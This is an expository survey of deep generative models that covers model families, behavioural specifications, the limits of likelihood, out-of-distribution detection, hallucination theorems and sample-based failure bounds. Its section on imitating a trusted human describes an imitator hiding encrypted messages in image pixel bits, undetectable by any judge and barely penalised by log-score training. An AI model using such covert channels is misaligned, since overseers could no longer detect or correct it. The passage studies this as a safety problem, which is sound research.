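# Specifying, evaluating and controlling the behaviour of deep generative models

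## What a deep generative model offers and what a behavioural specification is

A deep generative model is a neural network that represents a probability distribution over outputs such as text, images, molecules or the trajectories of moving objects. Developers train the network on a large set of examples, and users then draw new outputs that resemble those examples. Large language models are deep generative models, as are the diffusion models behind many image generators. Because the outputs are random, the same prompt can produce secure code on one run and insecure code on the next, so a precise claim about the model's behaviour has to be about probabilities.

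Sampling means drawing an output at random from the model's distribution. The density, or likelihood, of an output y is the number p(y) that the model assigns to it. For text, p(y) is an ordinary probability. For images and other continuous outputs it is a probability per unit of volume, so it can exceed 1, and only its integral over a region is a probability. To measure how far a distribution q departs from another distribution p, statisticians use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

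KL(q ‖ p) = the average, over outputs y drawn from q, of log( q(y) / p(y) )

The divergence is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and infinite when q gives positive probability to outputs that have zero probability under p. Swapping q and p generally changes its value.

### The main families

*How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) sorts generative models by whether they produce an output in one pass from random noise, piece by piece, or by repeatedly revising a whole draft.

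Autoregressive models work piece by piece. They rest on the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution whatever:

p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The network supplies each factor. In a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training raises the probability the network gives to the actual next token in real text. During generation, each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next one. Multiplying the factors gives an exact density, but according to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), sequential sampling is slow.

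A variational autoencoder (VAE) starts from a latent variable z, a vector of random numbers from a simple distribution such as a standard Gaussian. A decoder network turns z into a distribution over outputs, and the sampler draws from that. The density is then p(y) = ∫ p(y | z) p(z) dz, an integral over every z that might have led to y, and for a realistic network it is generally out of reach. Training therefore adds an encoder network, which supplies an approximate distribution q(z | y) over the latent values behind a given example, and raises a lower bound instead:

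log p(y) ≥ (average of log p(y | z) over z drawn from q(z | y)) − KL( q(z | y) ‖ p(z) )

*Deep Generative Modelling* (Bond-Taylor, Leach and colleagues, 2021) derives the gap between the two sides as the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true distribution of z given y. A poor encoder therefore gives a loose bound.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also begins with a random z, but its generator maps z straight to an output. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated examples from real ones, and the generator is trained to make them harder to tell apart. The discriminator is not needed after training. This procedure does not produce a density. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, adds that a density in the usual sense often does not exist. For example, when z has fewer dimensions than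 the output, the generator's outputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface in the space of possible images.

Normalising flows keep the single pass and make it reversible. The designer builds the map f from noise to output out of layers that have an exact inverse. In the simplest kind, an additive coupling layer, half of the numbers pass through unchanged, a network computes a shift from them, and the layer adds that shift to the other half; subtracting the same shift undoes the step. Reversibility gives the density through the change-of-variables formula:

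log p(y) = log p(z) + log |det J|, where z = f⁻¹(y) and J is the matrix of derivatives of f⁻¹ at y

The determinant corrects for the way f stretches or squeezes volume.

Diffusion models generate a sample by refining all of it over many steps. During training, a fixed procedure adds Gaussian noise to real examples, and the network learns to predict the noise. Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Up to a known factor, predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. Flow matching, a closely related method, trains the network to predict a velocity, which is the average direction in which a sample at a given point and time should move on its way from noise to data. A numerical solver then follows the velocities. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) ranks diffusion and flow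 matching as the state of the art for drawing samples and reports that GANs and VAEs have become less common, though VAEs are still used to compress data before another model works on it.

### Three operations

A user may want a random output, the density of a particular output, or a random output that meets some condition. Model families differ in which of these they support.

| Family | Draw a sample | Compute a density | Sample under a condition |
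|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Yes, one piece at a time | Exact | Easy for a fixed beginning, hard in general |
| VAE | Yes, in one pass | Lower bound | Hard |
| GAN | Yes, in one pass | No | Hard |
| Normalising flow | Yes, in one pass | Exact | Hard |
| Diffusion and flow matching | Yes, usually in many steps | Approximate and expensive | Hard in the worst case |

The entry on diffusion densities leaves out a disagreement. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) calls recovering the density from a score-based model "typically intractable", and Peharz largely agrees, while Bond-Taylor and colleagues class it as approximate. The amount of computation required explains most of the difference. Along the path that a flow-matching solver follows, the log density changes at a rate equal to minus the divergence of the velocity, so one can compute the density by integrating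 that rate. Ai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models*, say that a single likelihood usually takes hundreds to thousands of network evaluations. Their method trains an extra output to predict the divergence, which cuts the number of evaluations by two orders of magnitude.

Conditioning a model on a label or a prompt is easy if the developer trained it to take that kind of input. Conditioning is hard when somebody chooses the condition after training, for example that a text must end in a particular word or that certain pixels must have particular values. Sampling exactly under such a condition means drawing from the posterior, which is the model's own distribution restricted to the outputs that satisfy the condition.

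For an autoregressive model, *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) identifies a fixed prefix as an easy condition, since the sampler simply starts from it. A condition on the rest of the text is harder. The correct probability of the next token is its ordinary probability multiplied by the chance that the remaining text will then meet the condition, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. According to *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025), standard language models cannot compute that chance because it is a sum over exponentially many continuations. Even for a condition as simple as a sequence of T tokens ending in the word "love", *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) counts on the order of |V|ᵀ sequences to sum over, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

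Conditional sampling can be hard even when a model gives exact densities. Flows with additive coupling layers offer both fast samples and exact densities. Whang, Lindgren and Dimakis (2020) prove in *Composing Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems* that, when some of such a flow's output coordinates are fixed, an efficient sampler for the rest would imply RP = NP. Fast randomised algorithms would then exist for problems where computer scientists expect none. The result also holds for approximate samplers, as long as the fixed coordinates must be matched exactly.

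For diffusion models, *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) starts from a one-way function f, which is easy to compute and infeasible to invert. Drawing a random pair (s, f(s)) is easy, because one can pick s and then compute f(s), but drawing a pair with a given second half requires inverting f. The proof hides f(s) in the fine structure of the data so that a network of modest size can still represent all the scores that ordinary sampling needs. If one-way functions exist, it follows that no conditioning method is both fast and correct for every diffusion model. This is a worst-case result, so it leaves open how hard conditioning is on photographs or medical scans.

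Probabilistic circuits, which Peharz studies, have a restricted structure that lets them compute conditional distributions exactly, in time polynomial in the size of the circuit. Because of these restrictions, some distributions that other models represent with few parameters need an exponentially large circuit.

### Behaviour and four ways to specify it

The behaviour of a generative model is determined by p(y | x), the distribution of its outputs y given an input x, which may be a prompt, a label or a partial measurement. Two networks with different weights behave identically if they give the same p(y | x) for every x. The sampling procedure also affects this distribution. Lowering a language model's temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, or running a diffusion model for fewer steps changes the output distribution without changing the weights.

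A behavioural specification states precisely which outputs, or which distributions over outputs, are acceptable, usually through a procedure that returns yes or no. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term oracle for a deterministic procedure that decides whether a complete response passes, such as a string match, a program analyser or a learned classifier. Any guarantee is then relative to the oracle, so if the oracle is a classifier that misses half of all toxic text, the specification is precise but captures toxicity poorly. A rule in ordinary language has to be translated into such a procedure before anyone can compute with it.

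The plainest form is a sample-wise constraint, a condition that every single output must meet. With C for the set of acceptable outputs, the requirement is

y ∈ C for every output y that the model can produce.

Huan, Lu and Aeron (2026), in *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation*, give the example of particle trajectories that must respect a conservation law within a tolerance. The satisfaction probability is the chance that a random output satisfies the constraint. For text, it is the sum of p(y | x) over all y in C, and for continuous outputs it is the integral over C. A strict constraint requires this probability to be 1. Huan and colleagues require only that it be at least b, with b below 1, because a strict constraint can prevent a model from closely matching its training data, as measured by KL divergence. If some of those data violate the constraint, a model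 that never violates it gives them zero density, so KL(data ‖ model), the divergence of the data distribution from the model, is infinite.

Sometimes the guarantee has to cover a whole range of inputs. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, write the output as f(x, z), with x the input and z the random latent variable, and require

Pr( c·f(x, z) + d ≥ 0 ) ≤ ε for every x in a set X.

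Here c and d are fixed numbers that define the violation, and ε is the tolerated failure probability. Their test case is a neural process, a network that receives a few points of an unknown function and predicts its values elsewhere. They trained it on cumulative distribution functions, which never exceed 1, so one natural specification is that, for every input x in X, the prediction reaches or passes an upper limit a with probability at most ε. The specification allows some failures because a Gaussian z can take arbitrarily extreme values and, on rare occasions, produce garbage. Nearly every such model would fail a requirement of zero failures. The bound must hold for every x because a model with a low average failure rate over X could still fail every time on a few inputs.

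Some requirements concern the outputs taken together. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, express such a distributional constraint as an average that must take a given value:

E[φ(y)] = μ

In their example, φ(y) is 1 when a text mentions a female character and 0 otherwise, and μ is 0.5. No single text can violate this constraint, so a checker that reads outputs one at a time would reject nothing, however unbalanced the collection became. Setting μ to 1 turns the formula back into a sample-wise constraint, as in their other requirement that every text be about sports. Many distributions meet both requirements, and Khalifa and colleagues choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original language model to preserve its fluency.

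A specification can also relate the outputs for one input to the outputs for another. Cumulative distribution functions never decrease, so the neural process should satisfy

Pr( f(x₁, z) > f(x₂, z) ) ≤ ε whenever x₁ ≤ x₂.

Dvijotham and colleagues also mention machine translation, where a harmless rewording of the source sentence should not change the meaning of the translation. The monotonicity formula has the same z on both sides, so it compares two predictions from one random draw. With independent draws, the requirement would be different and often harder to meet, because sampling noise could reverse the order of two close values.

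### Describing, evaluating and controlling a two-token model

Describing a model's behaviour means stating precisely what its outputs are like. Evaluating it means deciding whether, or how often, the outputs meet a specification, and controlling it means changing the outputs so that they do. Being able to do one of these does not guarantee being able to do the others. For example, a company can control what its customers see by discarding every failing output, without knowing the failure rate, while an auditor may know the failure rate precisely but have no way to lower it.

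A language model with two-token outputs is small enough for exact arithmetic. Its first token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The second token is "ok" with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, and otherwise it is "bad". The specification is that the output ends in "ok".

| Output | Probability | Meets the specification |
|---|---|---|
| A ok | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | Yes |
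| A bad | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 | No |
| B ok | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090 | Yes |
| B bad | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.010 | No |

The four rows describe the behaviour completely. Evaluation takes one more line, the satisfaction probability:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099

The model meets its specification about one time in ten. Suppose a developer controls it by retraining it so that A and B are equally likely, with the second step unchanged. The satisfaction probability rises to 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.455. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. The divergence of the old model from the new is about 0.37 nats.

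All of this is easy because only two outputs end in "ok". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses ten tokens long, the sum for the satisfaction probability would have about 2 × 10⁴² terms.

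## What likelihood and data-matching say about a model's behaviour

For a realistic model nobody can add up the probabilities of all the acceptable outputs, so developers usually rely on a different number, the test log-likelihood. They take examples that they kept out of training, compute log p(y) for each one and average the results. With enough examples, the average depends on how closely the model matches the distribution that the data came from:

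average of log p(y) over the data = −H(data) − KL( data ‖ model )

H(data) is the entropy of the data, the average negative log of the data's own density. It does not depend on the model, so raising the likelihood is equivalent to lowering the divergence. For language models, developers usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so lower perplexity means higher likelihood.

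### Mixtures with nearly the same likelihood

A model can have an excellent test likelihood and produce almost nothing but noise. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, explain this with a construction that they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Suppose that p is a very good model of small colour images and that q produces white noise. A third model, m, draws from p one time in a hundred and from q the rest of the time, so its density is

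m(y) = 0.01·p(y) + 0.99·q(y)

The second term is never negative. Dropping it gives m(y) ≥ 0.01·p(y), and taking logarithms gives

log m(y) ≥ log p(y) − log 100

On any image, the log-likelihood of the mixture m is at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats, below that of p. This limit stays the same for larger images, while log-likelihoods grow in proportion to the number of pixels. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, the log-likelihoods of different models can be thousands of nats apart. A developer who ranked models by test likelihood would place m above any rival that trailed p by more than 4.61 nats, although 99 of every 100 images from m are noise.

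Good samples are also poor evidence of high likelihood. A lookup table that returns stored training images with imperceptible noise added produces convincing pictures, but its likelihood on new images is very low. If the lookup table replaces the white noise in m, the mixture produces realistic images 99% of the time, and the log-likelihood again drops by at most 4.61 nats.

Many behavioural specifications concern failures that are much rarer, and these cost even less likelihood. Let b be a component that produces only faulty outputs, and let the model use it with probability ε:

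m(y) = (1 − ε)·p(y) + ε·b(y)

Dropping the second term again gives log m(y) ≥ log p(y) + log(1 − ε). The fault therefore lowers the log-likelihood by at most −log(1 − ε) nats per output, which is close to ε when ε is small. For ε = 0.001, this is about 0.001 nats, or two millionths of a nat per token in a 500-token reply from a language model. Yet a service that sends a million replies a day would send about a thousand faulty ones.

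A larger test set hardly helps. A direct comparison of m with p would reveal the loss, because it is the same tiny amount on every test example that b cannot produce. But a developer who already had the fault-free p would use p instead of m. Ordinary differences in fit between two separately trained models are far larger than 0.001 nats.

The weakness comes from the direction of the divergence. KL(data ‖ model) is an average over the data, so it doesn't include outputs that never occur in the data. KL(model ‖ data) is an average over the model's own outputs, and it would be infinite if b produced anything impossible under the data distribution. But computing it requires the density of the data, which nobody has. Theis and colleagues show the effect of the choice of divergence by fitting a single Gaussian to data with several clusters. Maximum likelihood avoided giving any data point a very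 small probability, but it put a lot of probability on regions without data. When they minimised the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to GAN training, the Gaussian fitted one cluster well and missed other parts of the data.

The input also affects how much a fault matters. If someone gives the 99% noise model part of a real photograph, x, and asks for the missing pixels, the good component's share of the answer is

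α = 1 / (1 + 99·q(x)/p(x))

A real photograph is vastly more probable under p than under white noise. Even if the difference were only 20 nats, the noise component's share would be about two in ten million, so the model would fill in photographs almost as well as p alone. The same formula can also let a component with a small weight dominate. Suppose the fault component b has an overall weight of only 0.001, but a particular prompt is a million times more probable under b than under p. For that prompt, b would supply about 99.9% of the answers. This would barely affect the average likelihood over ordinary test data.

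Perplexity has further problems as a way to choose between language models. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that if a compact decoder-only Transformer predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it predicts incorrectly but with very low perplexity. They also find that a more confident model must be correspondingly more accurate to have lower perplexity. For example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy, and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9, has an average loss of 0.325 nats. A model with 92% accuracy that always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.378 nats, so perplexity would favour the less accurate model.

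GANs have no computable density, so evaluators have sometimes estimated one with a Parzen window, which means drawing samples and placing a small Gaussian around each. Theis and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a model that only returns cluster centres of the training images. The method gave the model 313 nats and real images 243, although the model's actual log-likelihood was minus infinity.

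### High density and typical outputs

An output's density does not reliably show whether the output is normal or strange, even for a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions. In a standard Gaussian with d dimensions, the log density at distance r from the centre is a constant minus r²/2, so the density is highest at the centre. But there is very little volume near the centre, and nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √d. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, d = 3,072, so the shell is about 55 units from the centre and the log density there is about 1,536 nats lower than at the centre.

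Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, picture such a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image, which has the highest density, yet samples never look like it. The same is true of discrete outputs. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence will never come up in practice. Information theorists call the outputs that a distribution does produce its typical set, defined as those for which −log p(y) is close to the entropy.

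Researchers had long proposed using densities to catch unfamiliar inputs, for instance by having a classifier refuse any image with a low density under a generative model. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) tested this by training Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then computing the likelihood of house numbers from the SVHN set. New CIFAR-10 images scored 3.464 bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. The house numbers scored only 2.389, so their log-likelihood was higher by about 3,300 bits per image.

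An autoregressive model and a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 photographs also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to the photographs. A Glow trained on house numbers did not show the reverse effect. The researchers traced the effect in flows partly to the variance of the data. House numbers vary less than the photographs, so they can lie nearer the high-density centre of the model's distribution. Even so, samples from the CIFAR-10 model never looked like house numbers.

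Later models also assign high likelihood to similar kinds of images. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports that the images with the highest likelihood under several diffusion models were blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. Images with little detail, which make smaller JPEG files, also tended to have higher likelihood. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) reports markedly higher probabilities for the greyscale images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, than for the colour ones.

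If a model's samples come from its typical set, one could test whether new data belong there too. The typicality test from 2019 averages −log p(y) over a batch of inputs and compares the result with an estimate of the model's entropy. It classifies the batch as foreign if the difference exceeds a threshold set by resampling held-out familiar data. The test catches data whose likelihood is either too high or too low, and it detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases. It fails when the foreign data's typical set lies inside the model's. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that nobody had yet made typicality work in general for a single input. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) is more favourable and cites good benchmark results for a variant that uses the gradient of the log-likelihood.

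Researchers also disagree about whether the 2018 result was a fault of particular models. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers perfectly with a different type of flow, the masked autoregressive flow, and even with a plain Gaussian. They blame the earlier failures on optimisation and model design. Their results were less encouraging when they trained models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and used handwritten digits as the unfamiliar data. The detection score in the table is the chance that a clothing image gets a higher likelihood than a digit, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

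| Model | Test log-likelihood (higher is better) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 294 | 0.865 |
| Masked autoregressive flow, 5 layers | 613 | 0.918 |
| Masked autoregressive flow, 10 layers | 1,749 | 0.735 |
| Block neural autoregressive flow | 1,906 | 0.5 |

The model with the best likelihood could not tell clothes from digits at all.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem would remain even if the model had learned the true density exactly. A probability density is measured per unit of volume in the data space, so it depends on the coordinates chosen for the data. Suppose a collection of cubes has side lengths spread evenly between 1 and 2 cm. If each cube is described by its side length, the density is the same for all of them. If it is described by its volume instead, the density is four times higher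 for the smallest cubes than for the largest, because the change-of-variables formula divides by the derivative of the volume, 3 × side². Neither description is more correct.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that an object's density can depend almost without limit on how the data are encoded, although whether the object is abnormal should not. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is a reversible re-encoding that changes only one coordinate and makes each point's density equal its score. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests fail for the same reason, since they too use only the density.

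One of their examples uses ordinary pixel values. Most pixels in an image are various shades of black, a few are white, and even fewer are one particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as odd. But black pixels are a thousand times as common as white ones and are spread over a thousand times the volume, so black and white have the same density. A density threshold or a typicality test would flag only the dark grey pixels.

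The proofs apply to continuous data. The probability of a text does not change with units of measurement, though it depends on somewhat arbitrary choices such as how the text is split into tokens. For continuous data, dividing p(y) by the density of y under some background distribution avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. Choosing the background amounts to making an explicit guess about where abnormal inputs come from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a related point with an experiment on image features, in which deliberately worsening the fit of a Gaussian mixture model steadily improved its detection of unfamiliar images.

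The issue is still open. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several earlier corrections, including likelihood ratios and adjustments for image complexity, and objects that they all reduce the model to one or a few summary numbers. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compares each input with a stored bank of familiar examples and distorts it more the less it resembles them. The method restores the expected order of likelihoods on standard benchmarks. It still works when the flow receives noise instead of the input, which suggests that much of the information comes from the bank and little from the flow's density.

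### Imitating a trusted source

These problems would matter less if the data came from a trustworthy source and a developer could be sure the model matched it. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider a system that answers questions as a particular human would. They suggest that "what a trusted human would have done, given time to think" could be a relatively safe goal for an AI system. The open problem is to find a measurable objective on which a system's score improves as it imitates the human more closely.

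One possible way to train a human-imitator is adversarially, as in a GAN, where the discriminator judges whether an answer came from the human. The imitator can only be as good as this judge. If the judge can assess grammar but not content, the imitator learns to write grammatical answers that may be false. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* notes the advantage that a capable judge can detect failure in an absolute sense. For example, if the human always solves Sudoku puzzles, the judge can check whether a proposed solution is correct.

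But some differences are practically impossible for any judge to detect. Suppose an imitator meant to produce pictures of cats hides messages in the least significant bits of the pixels. Taylor and colleagues note that if it encrypts the messages with a third party's public key, those bits look random, as they would in an ordinary picture. Without the private key, even a judge more intelligent than the imitator has no effective way to find the messages.

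The other candidate is to score the imitator by the log probability it gives to the human's actual answers, which Arbital calls retrodiction. An imitator that always hid messages would score badly, since it would give very little probability to ordinary pictures, whose last bits are random, so Arbital lists the absence of the hidden-message problem as an advantage. This advantage is limited, because by the mixture argument an imitator that hid a message in one picture out of a thousand would lose at most 0.001 nats per picture.

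A log score also does not measure how good the imitation is in absolute terms. The best possible score is −H(data), the negative entropy of the person's answers, which is unknown. If a model fails at Sudoku, its score is lower than it could be, but nobody can tell from the score alone that a better one was achievable. Training on a log score also raises a computational problem. Variational autoencoders are one practical method, but according to Taylor and colleagues they can only imitate a human efficiently with "reversible" algorithms, roughly those whose intermediate steps one can recover from the answer. Nobody has shown that every task that is easy to imitate is also easy to model in this way.

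A model that matches its data perfectly also reproduces the mistakes in it. If 1% of a programmer's answers contain a security flaw, so will 1% of the answers from a model that matches the programmer perfectly. In general, such a model's satisfaction probability equals the share of the data that meets the specification. If all the data meets the specification, a perfectly matched model never fails, but a model that only approximates the data can still fail.

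### Calibration and hallucination

Language models often produce plausible false statements, called hallucinations. Part of the cause is statistical and would remain even if all the training data were true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves this for a simplified setting in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, like what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, so no rule can tell true claims from false ones.

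The theorem concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to the claims in a text. If a model is calibrated, all the claims that it generates with roughly the same probability appear, taken together, about as often in its output as in real text. They define calibration for claims because one fact can be worded in many ways, so the probability of a single sentence is a poor measure of how often a model makes the claim.

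They argue that new documents will contain some facts absent from the training data. The missing mass is the probability that the next document contains such a fact. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to claims that are not in its training data. Since the training data doesn't show which of these claims are true, and far more of them are false, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

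The missing mass can be estimated from the training data alone. The Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical method, is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents n. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − c₁ · (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − c₂/√n

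where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The last two terms are small when falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and the training set is large. If half of all posts about people's lunches report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes.

The bound relies on a regularity assumption that all unseen claims are, on average, equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala also prove weaker versions under milder assumptions, but *Innovation* (2026) finds that one of these becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen claims. The result does not cover facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic, or facts that appear many times. Book and article titles usually appear in many places, so there is no purely statistical reason for a model to invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity might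 be one cause of such errors.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend the argument to all kinds of errors, and to models that have prompts and can answer "I don't know". They start from a yes-or-no task, deciding whether a given text is valid. Half of the test cases are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task: call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of possible errors. If V is the set of valid texts and the training data contain no errors, then

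error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to the texts the classifier labels valid.

To check the bound, suppose that a model knows nothing about the birthdays of some group of people and gives each of the 365 possible dates the same probability for each person. Each claim's probability is then just below the threshold, so the classifier calls every claim an error. It is wrong about the true claims, which are half of the test cases. It calls no claims valid, so δ is zero. There are 364 false dates for every true one, so the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

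A model that matched an error-free training distribution exactly would make no errors, but Kalai and colleagues point out that learning the distribution that precisely would take a prohibitive amount of data. Calibration is much easier to achieve, and training for likelihood tends to produce it. The models in these theorems are therefore good by the usual statistical standard, and their errors do not come from poor training data.

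None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that only repeats true training documents, but both are poor models of the data. Post-training, the further training after the main likelihood stage, can move a model part of the way in this direction. Kalai and Vempala cite OpenAI's measurements on GPT-4, in which post-training reduced hallucinations but made the model's confidence on a multiple-choice exam less accurate. They also mention giving the model a database of facts to consult as it writes.

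Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training would help more if evaluations were scored differently. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model had a better than even chance of being right. They want the main benchmarks to stop penalising honest uncertainty, since adding a few specialised hallucination tests would not change what developers optimise for. *I-CALM* (2026) tries to change the incentive by encouraging abstention without retraining the model.

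### Valid generation and breadth

If a model avoids errors by producing only safe outputs, it may leave out many correct ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study this without using probabilities. An adversary picks a language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string it has not yet seen. It succeeds if, after some finite time, all its outputs belong to the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can do this for every countable list of candidates, even when no algorithm could work out which language the adversary picked.

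For example, suppose one candidate language contains all the positive and negative whole numbers, and each of the others contains all the negative numbers but only the positive numbers up to some limit, with one candidate for each limit. However many examples the algorithm has seen, it cannot rule out that the largest positive number so far is the limit. It can keep producing new negative numbers without ever being wrong, but if the true language contains all the whole numbers, its output leaves out every positive one.

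The first results suggested that this loss was unavoidable. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, proved that if no algorithm can identify the true language, none from a large class can be both eventually valid and fully broad. The class, which includes Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, consists of those for which a computer can decide whether a given string is a possible output. If identification is possible, so is broad generation. Charikar and Pabbaraju independently found similar negative results in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extended the negative results to every formal definition of breadth proposed by then, and examined what information beyond valid examples might help.

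More recent work replaces the all-or-nothing requirement with lower density, a measure of how much of the true language an algorithm covers. It is based on the share of the language's first N strings, listed in a fixed order, that the algorithm eventually produces. The lower density is the highest level that this share stays above once N is large enough, to within an arbitrarily small margin. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) introduced this measure and, according to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), first guaranteed a lower density of at least 1/8. The guarantee has since risen to 1/2 for every countable list of languages, which is the best possible.

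So an algorithm can always be eventually valid and still cover half of the language in this averaged sense. Kleinberg (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, measures coverage inside stretches of the list and finds that there can be sparse holes, regions with poor coverage that are too rare to affect the overall density. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let an algorithm make infinitely many errors as long as their share of all outputs tends to zero. Such an algorithm can handle some uncountable collections of languages that no algorithm can handle with finitely many errors.

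The theorems do not establish when the last error will occur, so they give no error rate for any particular trained model. They show that validity and breadth need separate guarantees. A specification that only forbids bad outputs is easiest to meet with a model whose outputs vary very little.

### What density is good for

Likelihood measures exactly how well a model compresses data. An ideal coding method stores an output y in about −log₂ p(y) bits, so the model with the higher test likelihood needs fewer bits. At 3.464 bits per dimension, the Glow model needs about 10,600 bits per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 24,576 bits uncompressed. The mixture with 99% noise compresses images almost as well as the original model, because it needs at most 6.6 extra bits per image.

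Pixel values are whole numbers, but flows and many other image models use continuous densities, which can become arbitrarily high at whole numbers. To prevent this, evaluators add uniform random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel value. Theis and colleagues prove that the average log-likelihood of the noisy data is then never higher than the average log-likelihood of the original data under a corresponding discrete model, so the resulting code length is not an underestimate.

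Likelihood is also sensible for comparing models that predict the same data in the same representation, when the aim is prediction and the log score is used to measure all errors. Two language models that split text into different tokens should be compared on the total log probability they assign to the same text, because the average per token depends on the number of tokens.

Finally, exact densities allow probabilities to be compared and added precisely. For a language model, one can compute how much more likely one reply is than another, or how much retraining has changed the probability of a known bad reply. If someone finds a set of distinct replies that violate a specification and their probabilities add up to 0.003, the satisfaction probability is guaranteed to be at most 0.997. Some methods for proving properties of language models build on such sums.

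## What can be established by drawing samples

A tester can also evaluate a model without using its density. The simplest way is to draw n outputs, run each through a checker and count the failures.

### Counting failures

Suppose that the true failure rate is r and that the samples are independent. The chance that all n of them pass is (1 − r)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−rn) when r is small. It drops to 5% when rn equals ln 20, which is about 3. A tester who sees no failures can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that

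failure rate ≤ 3/n

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one test in twenty would find no failures. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes ln 100, or about 4.6.

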